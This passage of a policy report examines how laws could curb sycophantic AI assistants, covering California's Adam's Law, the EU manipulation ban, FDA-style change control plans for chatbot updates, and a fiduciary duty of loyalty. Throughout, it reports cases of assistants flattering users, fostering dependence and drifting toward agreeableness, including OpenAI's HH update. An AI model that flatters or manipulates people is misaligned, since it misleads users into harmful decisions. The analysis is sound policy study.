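California went much further with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. Operators that allow children to use their chatbots must take reasonable measures to stop them from using "excessive praise or flattery", encouraging emotional dependence or claiming to be sentient, according to Mondaq's *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR*. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, they must also assess the risks to children and document how they will reduce those risks. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And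 Social Media Laws* describes the law as the first in the country to require independent child safety audits of these operators.

Under California's companion chatbot law, a child's chatbot may not by default keep a lasting memory of conversations or send push notifications, and use stops after one hour at a stretch or two hours a day (National Law Review, *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*). Only a parent can change these settings, although some exceptions on memory apply from the age of 16. The time limits cap how much use an operator can gain from a child, however agreeable the chatbot becomes.

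The law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) point out that a chatbot need not be designed for companionship to fall within the law's definition. Operators must determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. A company that chose the second option would have to limit flattery for adults too.

Whether an update requires a new assessment depends largely on whether it counts as a substantial modification. OpenAI expected HH to be a fairly subtle change, so a company in its position might have concluded that no new assessment was necessary. Gradual drift raises the same problem, because five small updates could together change an assistant considerably even if none was substantial on its own. Regulators could close this gap by requiring companies to compare each version with the last one they assessed.

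Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. At the lower maximum, the penalty for 20,000 affected children would equal a $100 million gain from an update. If the company thought it had only a 10 percent chance of paying, the expected penalty would equal that gain at 200,000 children. Families can also sue, but they must prove actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress."

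Independent audits could reveal whether a company's protections work. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and by October the watchdog Common Sense Media had found that some of its protections did not work as intended, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*.

### Manipulation and catastrophe

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation of adults as well as children. The ban covers AI systems whose manipulative or deceptive techniques impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to do something they would not otherwise have done, in a way that causes or is likely to cause someone significant harm. The harm can be financial, and the ban applies to systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour even if that was not their objective.

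The restaurant owner's case might therefore qualify, but a regulator would have to show that praise for her plan was a manipulative technique and not just bad advice, and that she would otherwise have kept her savings. Flattery that leaves people slightly too sure of themselves would rarely meet that standard. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with OpenAI's reported annualised revenue of $40 billion, 7 percent would be $2.8 billion. The risk of such a fine gives companies a reason to test for sycophancy, although the ban does not prescribe a test.

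European regulators have also used privacy law against companion apps. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Italy fined Replika €5 million, partly over age checks.

Laws on the most powerful AI models mostly concern disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. An update that drove 500 people into crisis one at a time would fall outside that definition. Company frameworks have similar limits. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the risks in its own framework ten days before it released HH.

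In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two other companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own controls would probably examine flattery only if the company had written a control for it.

The table summarises how far the main measures reach.

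| Measure | Makes someone look for the drift | Lets someone block an update | Compels correction after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 promises | Yes, through sycophancy tests | Yes, but they don't say who | No |
| Attorneys general's letter | Asks for tests and audits | Asks for named executives | Asks for recalls |
| FTC study of companion chatbots | Only asks what companies test | No | No |
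| SB 243 and New York's companion law | No | No | Not for flattery alone |
| Adam's Law | Yes, for children and substantial changes | Indirectly, since the assessment must come first | Through penalties and court orders |
| EU manipulation ban | Not expressly | No | If it causes or is likely to cause significant harm |
| SB 53 | Only for catastrophic risks | No | No |

### Cost, vagueness and paternalism

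Industry groups opposed Adam's Law mainly because of its cost. According to the California State Assembly, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill was too prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network objected that it would cost startups disproportionately. Age checks, parental controls and audits are expensive for a small company, but a before-and-after sycophancy test is inexpensive because a few hundred prompts can reveal a five-point rise. A legislature could therefore require the test of every company and audits only of those with many users.

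Differences between state laws add to the cost of compliance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states that year. A shared test would spare companies from measuring flattery differently in each state. However, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies want these laws worded to exempt some key products. An exemption for general-purpose assistants would exclude the products in which most people encounter flattery.

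The charge of vagueness is stronger. Adam's Law forbids "excessive" praise, but a child who has finished a difficult essay deserves some praise. The law also leaves "serious emotional distress" undefined. A company that fears penalties may make its assistant cold to everyone, much as the models tested in *FIGS* withheld appropriate validation when told to prioritise accuracy. Regulators could avoid defining the right amount of praise by asking companies to explain any large increase from the previous version on a fixed test. That would catch drift but miss an assistant that had always flattered people.

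Rules about what a chatbot may write also raise free-speech problems. Opponents of the FTC's proposed policy statement call it unconstitutional regulation of speech, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI ‘Ideological Bias’ Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026). Requiring companies to test and disclose interferes less with an assistant's answers than banning flattery, but companies could challenge compulsory disclosure too.

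Adults may want an agreeable assistant, and many people who knew what critics said about GPT-4o still asked for it back. Overriding their choice is harder to justify than protecting a child. But someone who mistakes flattery for an objective opinion has not knowingly chosen to be flattered, and neither has a partner or relative who suffers from the advice. A company could make its assistant candid by default and let adults switch to a more supportive version that is honestly labelled. The restaurant owner could then choose the kind of advice she wanted, though a person with a delusion might choose the supportive version because it agreed with them.

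## Could updates be governed like changes to medical devices?

Adam's Law requires a new assessment when a company substantially modifies a chatbot that children use, but a company may honestly regard each update as minor. American medical-device law avoids this problem by letting a manufacturer agree with the regulator, in advance, which changes it may make and which tests each change must pass. A chatbot company could follow the same procedure, but its tests would be less reliable, and no American regulator approves general assistants before release.

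### How device plans work

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, including software that helps diagnose disease. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency judges a device at one point in time and expects the device to stay largely the same. This approach suits a hip implant better than software that its maker keeps retraining, because each significant change would normally need another submission.

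In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Code, *Title 21—Food and Drugs*). It lets a manufacturer change a device without a new submission if the change follows a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) authorised by the FDA. The device must already be safe and effective without the planned changes. Under the same rule, a chatbot company could not win approval for a flattering assistant by promising to correct it later.

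The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says a plan for AI software should have three parts, which the August 2025 edition keeps. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks set beforehand, and release it. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together. Manufacturers are legally bound by the statute but not by the guidance.

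In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software warns hospital staff when an intensive-care patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. However much it reduces false alarms, the new version must still detect real emergencies almost as well as the original. If it fails its test, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. The manufacturer may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

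A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission, even if it is an improvement. For example, if the retrained software can predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't add that claim without going back to the FDA. It must also go back if it makes a planned change but departs from the agreed method, such as by using a different standard for correct answers. The equivalent for a chatbot company would be replacing the AI model that scores its test replies. Departing from a plan generally makes a device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

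### One device and its update

Fibresolve, from the company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024, along with a plan for later changes. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes one planned change. The first version used only the scan, and the second also uses the patient's age, sex and a breathing measurement.

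IMVARIA had to show that the second version was less than ten percentage points worse than the first, both at detecting the disease and at ruling it out. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | −1.2 to +9.1 points |
| Patients without it correctly identified | 86.6% | 88.0% | −0.5 to +3.7 points |

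Both intervals lie well above −10, so the update passed. They also include zero, so the results do not establish that the second version is better. At least one of the researchers works for IMVARIA. The 300 patients were the same as in the main study of the first version. Reusing them makes the comparison more precise, but a manufacturer that keeps reusing a test can gradually fit its product to that test. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

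### A plan for a chatbot's personality

Suppose a company wants permission to update the personality of an assistant that gives sycophantic replies to 10 percent of a fixed set of test prompts. Its plan could permit changes to tone, length and format. The company would need new approval to replace the underlying model, expand the assistant's memory or train on a new signal from users' reactions.

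The plan also needs a ceiling on sycophancy, which in this example is three percentage points above the original version's rate. The ceiling is tied to the original because if each version only had to stay within three points of the previous one, five updates could raise the rate from 10 to nearly 25 percent. The FDA recommends comparing a modified device with both its original and its most recent version.

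As with Fibresolve, the company would have to show that any deterioration was smaller than the limit. If d is the measured rise and n the number of prompts, an update passes when

d + 1.645 × √(0.16/n) < 0.03

The second term allows for chance at the 5 percent level, and 0.16 is the share of verdicts that would differ between two runs of an unchanged assistant, based on Klem and Peters's results. With 500 prompts, the allowance for chance is 2.9 points, so even an unchanged assistant would fail about half the time. With 1,100 prompts, that assistant would pass 80 percent of the time.

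This rule reverses the usual incentive. When a company only has to report whether it found a significant rise in flattery, it benefits from a small test, which is more likely to miss a real change. Under this rule, a small test makes the update more likely to fail, so the company has a reason to test thoroughly.

The assistant should have to pass separate tests in long conversations and with simulated users who are grieving, delusional or suicidal, because an overall average can hide harm to a small group, as Williams and colleagues' experiment showed. But each added test gives a harmless update another chance to fail. If the update has an 80 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests, it will pass all five only about a third of the time. Restoring the overall chance to 80 percent would take about 2,000 prompts or conversations per test.

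The company must not be allowed to keep testing new versions of an update until one passes. An update whose true rise is exactly three points has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the company built 20 such versions and tested each independently, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one would pass. The company should therefore report every failure to whoever oversees the plan, and test later attempts on prompts it has not used before.

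After passing, the update could go to 1 percent of users for two weeks, then to 10 percent, then to everyone. Staff would score a sample of real conversations at each stage. If sycophancy rose more than three points above the rate for users still on the old version, the company would have to restore the last version that passed.

The company would consider retention only after an update had passed every test. If it instead combined the measures into one score that gave retention and sycophancy equal weight, a four-point gain in retention could cancel out a four-point rise in sycophancy.

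### Would the plan have stopped HH?

The table applies the plan to HH, OpenAI's April 2025 update.

| Step in the plan | Probable effect on HH |
|---|---|
| List of permitted changes | A new review, because OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs ratings |
| Sycophancy ceiling | Failure, but only if OpenAI had built a test |
| Long conversations and vulnerable users | Unknown, and also dependent on new tests |
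| No credit for retention | No effect by itself, because no formal test had failed |
| Staged release | Little effect if staff looked only at ratings and usage |
| Rollback trigger | A return to a version that had passed, not necessarily to GG |

Only the list of permitted changes would have stopped HH without a measurement of flattery, but that conclusion relies on hindsight. OpenAI considered thumbs ratings useful, so someone drafting a plan in early 2025 might well have permitted them.

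Applying the ceiling would have required a sycophancy test, which OpenAI's release process lacked. Advance approval would have helped, because a company must name its tests before it can make any changes under a plan. The review would have exposed the gap months before HH, but only if the regulator had thought to ask how OpenAI would detect flattery.

Changes in HH that each looked beneficial alone apparently increased flattery when combined. The impact assessment addresses this problem too, because the FDA asks manufacturers to consider how one change affects another and what all of them do together. But without a sycophancy test, OpenAI could have assessed the combination and still measured the wrong things.

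The plan would also have to treat an expert tester's written objection as a failed test until staff had investigated it. Without this rule, the plan would have given the concern that HH seemed slightly off no more weight than it actually received.

### How assistants differ from devices

The main difficulty is that changes under a device plan must keep the device within its intended use, and a general assistant has no single purpose. In another of the FDA's examples, software that helps doctors assess skin lesions would need a new submission before its maker offered it directly to patients. But people already use the same general assistant to write code, discuss a divorce and decide whether to open a restaurant. A regulator could still approve a plan that covers only one kind of conversation, such as personal advice. An update to the shared model would then have to pass the personal-advice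 tests even if the company had made it to improve coding.

Assistants also lack a measure as firm as a diagnosis. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues note that experts agree only moderately when they diagnose pulmonary fibrosis from scans and clinical findings, but for about 95 percent of the patients in the Fibresolve study, doctors also had lung tissue to help settle the diagnosis. No comparable test can show whether the restaurant owner should have heard more criticism. Expert raters could agree on clear cases, such as praise for stopping medication without advice. A plan that set limits only for those cases would be easier to defend, but it would not limit milder flattery.

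The frequency of chatbot updates is less of an obstacle than their scope. A plan can allow a change every month, and the FDA will even consider plans for software that updates itself, but it wants a limited number of specific changes. Fibresolve's update had one. A new version of a chatbot may combine fresh data, new reward signals and a different base model, and *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a device plan does not permit unrestricted model replacement. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 would therefore have needed a new approval.

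The FDA can also refuse a plan, which gives manufacturers a reason to write a strict one. A chatbot company that adopted a plan voluntarily could rewrite it once it became inconvenient. Publishing the plan would still help, because a regulator could prove a breach of a numerical limit more easily than a breach of loosely worded promises like those OpenAI made in May 2025.

### Chatbots used for mental health

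The FDA's authority over a chatbot depends on the chatbot's intended use. In November 2025, the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI in products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). The chair said the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

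A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression may need the FDA's authorisation, while a company whose general-purpose assistant has the same kinds of conversations probably does not. This gives companies a reason to avoid medical claims even if they know many people use their product for emotional support.

The committee's concerns apply to both kinds of product. ICT&Health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025) reports that members warned about people's susceptibility to what AI tells them, the difficulty of monitoring suicidal thoughts and the effects of long-term use. The law firm Sidley wrote that month, in *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025), that the FDA was only beginning to develop its approach to these devices. The agency therefore had little experience, even with chatbots sold as therapy, to pass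 on to anyone regulating general assistants.

### Europe's version

The European Union's AI Act extends the idea beyond medicine to other high-risk systems, such as some that employers use to select staff. A substantial modification to one of these systems will require a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a company can avoid a new assessment for changes it defined in its first assessment and recorded in its technical documentation.

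The Act does not specify how detailed that description must be. If a company could write only "improvements to personality", it would have permission for almost any change, including HH. An assistant that discusses restaurant plans would also not normally count as high-risk, so the rule would not cover most of the conversations in which flattery does harm.

A legislature could repair Adam's Law by borrowing the European approach. Any change outside an approved plan, or any series of changes that pushed sycophancy over the ceiling, would count as substantial and require a new assessment. This would make it harder for companies to describe each update as minor.

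### Speed, cost and the record so far

Most evidence on device plans concerns how many manufacturers use them. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43, or 5.4 percent, had a plan, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). Low use does not show that plans fail, because some manufacturers may have had no significant changes to make, but it does mean regulators have limited experience with them. The study did not measure whether devices stayed safe after an update.

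The public record is incomplete too. Dabek and colleagues found that 72 percent of the plans reported all four items they looked for: the planned changes, how users would learn of them, the protocol and the impact assessment. If companies left similar gaps when disclosing chatbot plans, outsiders could not always tell whether an update had stayed within the plan's limits.

A common objection to requiring approval for updates is that it would delay safety fixes. For medical devices, plans are meant to reduce delays. The surgeons' white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* argues that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients. But device manufacturers would otherwise need a separate approval for each significant change. Chatbot companies usually need no approval at all, so the same plan would slow them down.

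An emergency rule would remove much of this drawback. The company could immediately restore any version that had passed, or edit the assistant's instructions to make it less agreeable, and then run the full tests within a week. Such a rule would have let OpenAI edit ChatGPT's instructions as quickly as it did, on the Sunday after HH's release. The later tests would still matter, because a hasty correction can make an assistant withhold appropriate validation, as in *FIGS*. Fixes that needed a new training method would still take longer, and some users would be worse off while they waited.

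Large companies could afford testing more easily. If the tests cost $200,000 a year, a company with a million users would pay 20 cents per user, and a company with a billion would pay 0.02 cents. Dabek and colleagues found that manufacturers with differing levels of experience could generally use the FDA's process, which is mildly reassuring. But they studied companies that had already brought a device through FDA review, so their finding is little evidence of how a start-up that has never dealt with a regulator would manage.

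A public body could reduce the burden by maintaining shared tests and running them for small developers. Exempting every small company would be simpler but riskier, because a companion app with a few hundred thousand users may depend more on users' attachment than a general assistant does.

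## Would a duty of loyalty change what assistants are built to do?

A change plan limits flattery only in the updates and tests that its writers anticipated. A duty of loyalty is broader, because it would require a company to put its users' interests ahead of its own whenever the two conflict. Doctors, lawyers and many financial advisers already owe such duties. The law is unsettled on whether chatbot makers do, and legislators have so far mostly preferred narrower rules that protect children.

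### What an adviser owes a client

A client who hands over her savings usually can't tell whether her adviser picked a fund because it suits her or because it pays him a commission. An adviser who must act for the client's benefit is called a fiduciary. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) give two justifications for this duty. One is that relying on an expert gives the expert power over the client. The other is economic. No contract can cover every choice an adviser will face, so the duty fills the gaps and lets a court review his conduct afterwards.

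Loyalty and care are separate duties. An adviser who recommends a fund to earn the commission is disloyal, however skilled he is. If he recommends a bad fund because he never read its accounts, he is careless. A company that never tests its assistant for flattery may breach a duty of care, while one that finds harmful flattery and keeps it for the subscription revenue breaches a duty of loyalty.

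### From personal data to advice

The law professor Jack Balkin extended the idea to technology companies, which he calls information fiduciaries because people depend on them and cannot see what they do with personal data (Balkin, 2015). Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, also law professors, developed a duty of loyalty for privacy law.

Flattery needn't involve misuse of data, so these theories do not fully cover it. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) come closer in *AI loyalty*, where they call a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises and discloses conflicts of interest and puts users first. They would tie a company's revenue to whether people use the assistant, not to what it does for them, for example by charging a subscription. That would discourage paid recommendations, but a subscription company still gains when flattery makes people renew.

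Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies the theory to assistants, arguing that a company takes on the duty when it designs a product that seems to act for the user and invites long-term reliance. He would judge this by what the company built the assistant for, how much users confide in it, and how long the company expects them to stay. In Lange's view, a company owes the duty to someone who has used its general assistant for months and shared many personal details with it, whatever the terms of service say. Lange is arguing as a philosopher, and a court might find that the company never promised loyalty, since people also use the product for recipes and spreadsheets.

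### A warmer version that sells

Suppose 1,000 subscribers a year ask an assistant about plans like the restaurant owner's. With the old version, 200 of them go ahead with a plan that loses $10,000 on average. With a warmer version, 230 do, because it makes them more confident. Ten more of the 1,000 also renew their $240 subscriptions. The company gains $2,400 and its users lose another $300,000.

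Under a duty of loyalty, the $2,400 would not justify keeping the warmer version. The company would have to show that the warmth itself served users, perhaps because more of them raised problems they had been hiding, and that this benefit outweighed the bad decisions. It would also need records of who chose the version and what evidence they used.

Benthall and Shekman imagine a trial in which a social media company argues that engagement shows what users want. They suggest that a court could find the company negligent for relying on engagement, by applying a "prudent user rule" based on research into addiction and wellbeing.

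Lange treats satisfaction ratings as an imperfect measure of users' interests, so relying on them is at first a failure of care. It becomes a failure of loyalty if the company knows the ratings are misleading and doesn't fix the problem because doing so would reduce engagement. By this test, OpenAI's release of HH looks more like a breach of care, since the company had not measured the flattery. OpenAI also sold GPT-4o after Altman had said the model was harming some users, which raises a question of loyalty, although the company had reasons besides revenue to keep it.

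Lange also argues that a conflict of interest is a breach even if it harms nobody, just as a trustee does wrong by investing the trust's money in her own venture, even if the venture succeeds. This could help plaintiffs who cannot prove that flattery caused their losses, because courts can often make a disloyal fiduciary surrender the profit without such proof. In the example, though, the profit would cover less than 1 percent of users' losses, so victims would still need compensation for the harm itself.

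A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if possible, neutralise it if not, and stop the conflicted activity if neither is possible. Lange would neutralise the conflict by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, and by having independent reviewers check the training. He doubts this is enough at present, because companies optimise assistants for the same engagement they profit from. But a company can hide retention figures from the people who choose its models. Approval ratings are harder to deal with, since they reflect good answers as well as flattery.

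### Disclosure and consent

The company might tell users that its assistant tends to agree with them. Aguirre and colleagues expect such notices to be buried in terms of use or to become so common that people dismiss them. Lange adds that users forget a warning or assume it doesn't apply to their current conversation. The experiments on personal conflicts support this concern, because participants often called the flattering chatbot objective.

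Consent has a similar limit. A patient must agree to an operation, but a surgeon who recommended it only for the fee is still at fault if she signs. A restaurant owner gives meaningful consent by knowingly switching on a supportive mode for an evening, but not by having accepted the terms of service two years earlier, particularly if the assistant has changed since then.

### Interests and wishes

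A fiduciary can serve a client by following her instructions or by pursuing her best interests. According to Benthall and Shekman, Richards and Hartzog prefer the second for digital services because users cannot understand the services well enough to instruct them fully. An email provider, for example, may keep deleted messages for a while in case someone deleted them by mistake.

It is much harder to decide what is best for someone who wants praise. A company could study what users do, ask them what they prefer or measure their wellbeing. Behaviour is a poor guide, since people often hire an adviser because they struggle to act in their own interest. Users' stated preferences change with the wording of the question, and their wellbeing depends on many things besides the assistant.

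Timing provides one clue. People tend to discount a benefit steeply when it is slightly delayed, but less steeply when both options are far off. A common formula is

value today = value when it arrives / (1 + k × months of delay)

Suppose praise is worth 4 to the restaurant owner when she hears it, candour is worth 10 six months later, and her discount rate k is 0.5 per month. During the conversation, praise is worth 4 and candour 2.5, so she prefers praise. A year before the conversation, praise is worth 0.57 and candour 1, so she would have chosen candour. A court could therefore give more weight to a setting she chose in advance than to her thumbs-up. This would not help with someone who wants validation at both times.

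Trust law judges investments by a standard of prudence, and a court could likewise ask whether a competent adviser who knew what the assistant knew would have mentioned her losses. The court would not need to decide whether she should have opened the second branch, and its answer should not depend on whether the restaurant later failed. Aguirre and colleagues distinguish clear disloyalty, such as a worse recommendation that earns the company a kickback, from cases where the user's interests are uncertain. Mild encouragement will often fall in the second group, and courts would probably not intervene.

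### When the correction is paternalistic

The same theory can restrict a company that wants to make its assistant franker. Lange describes a developer that makes its assistant challenge users more often, expecting to lose engagement but believing the change is good for users. Although the developer announces the change in advance, Lange still considers it a breach of good faith, because users never authorised the developer to impose its view of how they should live.

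This protects adults from a company that thinks it knows best, but it is awkward to apply to drift. A user who joined before the assistant became flattering could see a correction as restoring what she signed up for, while someone who joined afterwards could call it an unauthorised change. By Lange's reasoning, a company has more freedom to design an assistant than to revise it, so good faith alone would favour whichever version a user met first. Loyalty would still count against a version that the company kept for the revenue it brought in.

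Lange allows changes that the law requires or that protect children and other people, and suggests offering configurable alternatives where possible. An optional supportive setting for adults would be one such alternative.

### Can a company serve users and shareholders?

Khan and Pozen make the best-known objection to Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. Directors of companies such as Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. Putting users first would seem to breach the directors' existing duties, but the new duty would mean little if shareholders still came first.

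In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch writes that Khan and Pozen, after conversations with Balkin, reported that he assumed legislators would have to curtail directors' duties to make his proposal work. Tuch thinks this concedes too much, because directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, while under Balkin's proposal the company would owe duties to users. Corporate law would require directors to make the company meet those duties, as it does with other legal obligations. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock already act as fiduciaries for customers while their directors serve shareholders.

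Tuch's legal argument is stronger, since Khan and Pozen's objection would count against almost any law that makes a company put customers before profit. But his answer depends on a legal duty that binds the company. In 2024, a Delaware judge dismissed a claim that Meta's directors should also have served shareholders' interests in their other investments. Directors who can focus on their own company's value are unlikely to put users first because of a philosophical argument alone.

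Some companies, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, a legal form that gives directors more room to act on interests other than profit. *A Strong First Step* (2026) explains that the board must balance profit against those interests. This is weaker than a duty of loyalty, because a board can consider users' interests and still decide in favour of revenue.

Khan and Pozen's economic objection is harder to answer. In *Symposium*, a summary of their essay, they argue that Facebook has little reason to put users first as long as only advertisers pay it. An assistant's subscribers do pay, but as the example shows, they may pay more for the version that serves them worse. Khan and Pozen also point out that Facebook supplies a communications network, not individual professional judgement. This objection is weaker against an assistant, which does give individual advice.

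### Other people and other companies

An assistant that is loyal to its user can harm other people. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a user has booked a dinner for a visiting secretary-general on his wedding anniversary, and his assistant resolves the conflict by delaying the visitor's plane. Aguirre and colleagues propose requiring advanced assistants to give other people's interests some minimum weight. A similar problem arises with flattery. A loyal assistant would have a reason to question a user's account of a quarrel with his partner if losing the relationship would hurt him. It would have less reason if only his partner would be harmed, so other law would have to protect her.

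Control may also be split between the developer of a model and the maker of an app that uses it. According to Lange, whoever sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, and whoever controls monitoring and revisions owes care and good faith.

The effects of a developer's changes and an app maker's changes can be difficult to separate. Suppose a companion app flatters users in 10 percent of replies. A developer's update alone would raise this to 15 percent, and a new instruction from the app maker alone would raise it to 20 percent, but together they raise it to 40 percent. The separate effects account for 15 points of the 30-point increase, and the combination accounts for the other 15. Each company could blame the other unless their contract required the developer to announce updates and the app maker to test them. Lange leaves open who owes the duties when people run or modify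 a freely available model themselves.

### What legislators have chosen

Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state legislation, describes North Carolina's SB 624 as a duty of loyalty bill. Legislators introduced the bill in 2025, and the tracker still listed its status as "introduced" in June 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states that had enacted companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. The table shows how other bills approached the problem.

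| Bill | Approach | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1064 | Would have kept chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms from children | Vetoed in 2025 |
| Missouri SB 1455 | Would have protected children from manipulative features | Failed in 2026 |
| Nebraska LB 525 | Protects children from extreme harms | Enacted in 2026 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Regulates companion chatbots | Enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

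Some of these measures borrow the language or methods of fiduciary law without imposing the full duty. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, he promised to work on a bill that served "the best interests of children", according to the California State Assembly. Adam's Law followed in September 2026. Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) cites the risk that children will become emotionally dependent on chatbots. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that the Washington law's definition of a companion chatbot could cover many ordinary customer-service bots, and lists the law among those that let individuals sue.

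Most chatbot proposals would let attorneys general seek civil penalties, and many would also let individuals sue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026). Proposals in New York, Virginia and Washington would make companies liable for certain harms to children. As with a fiduciary duty, a company could not disclaim this liability in its terms of service.

### A full duty or narrower bans

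A narrow ban prohibits specific practices, such as making users feel guilty when they try to leave. Regulators can check for that with a few test conversations. But a company can comply and still exploit users' dependence in another way. A duty of loyalty would also cover designs that legislators had not foreseen, such as an assistant that learns which users reward agreement and flatters only them.

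| | Duty of loyalty | Narrow ban |
|---|---|---|
| New forms of drift | Covered if the company puts its interests first | Missed until legislators act |
| What a regulator must prove | A conflict of interest and how it shaped a decision | That the assistant has a banned feature |
| Certainty for companies | Low until courts decide cases | Higher, if the wording is clear |
| Main danger | Lawsuits over ordinary bad advice | Compliance without much change |

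Balkin's theory might also help such a law survive a free-speech challenge. According to a post on TeachPrivacy, he argues that the First Amendment permits somewhat more regulation of information fiduciaries than of other speakers. Khan and Pozen doubt that this advantage would survive the Supreme Court's recent decisions. They also fear that a fiduciary law would take the place of stronger measures against large technology companies. Lange presents his proposed duties as an addition to regulation, but a company could still use them to argue that no further rules are needed.

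Legislators could combine both approaches. Benthall and Shekman describe a "loyalty two-step", which pairs a general ban on conflicts of interest with specific rules for particular situations. For assistants, the specific rules could forbid companies from choosing a model's personality based on its effect on retention, and require a sycophancy test before each update. Users could sue over breaches of these rules, while only an attorney general could enforce the general duty. That would reduce the risk of a lawsuit every time a user's business fails, but the broader protection would depend on each attorney general's willingness to enforce it.
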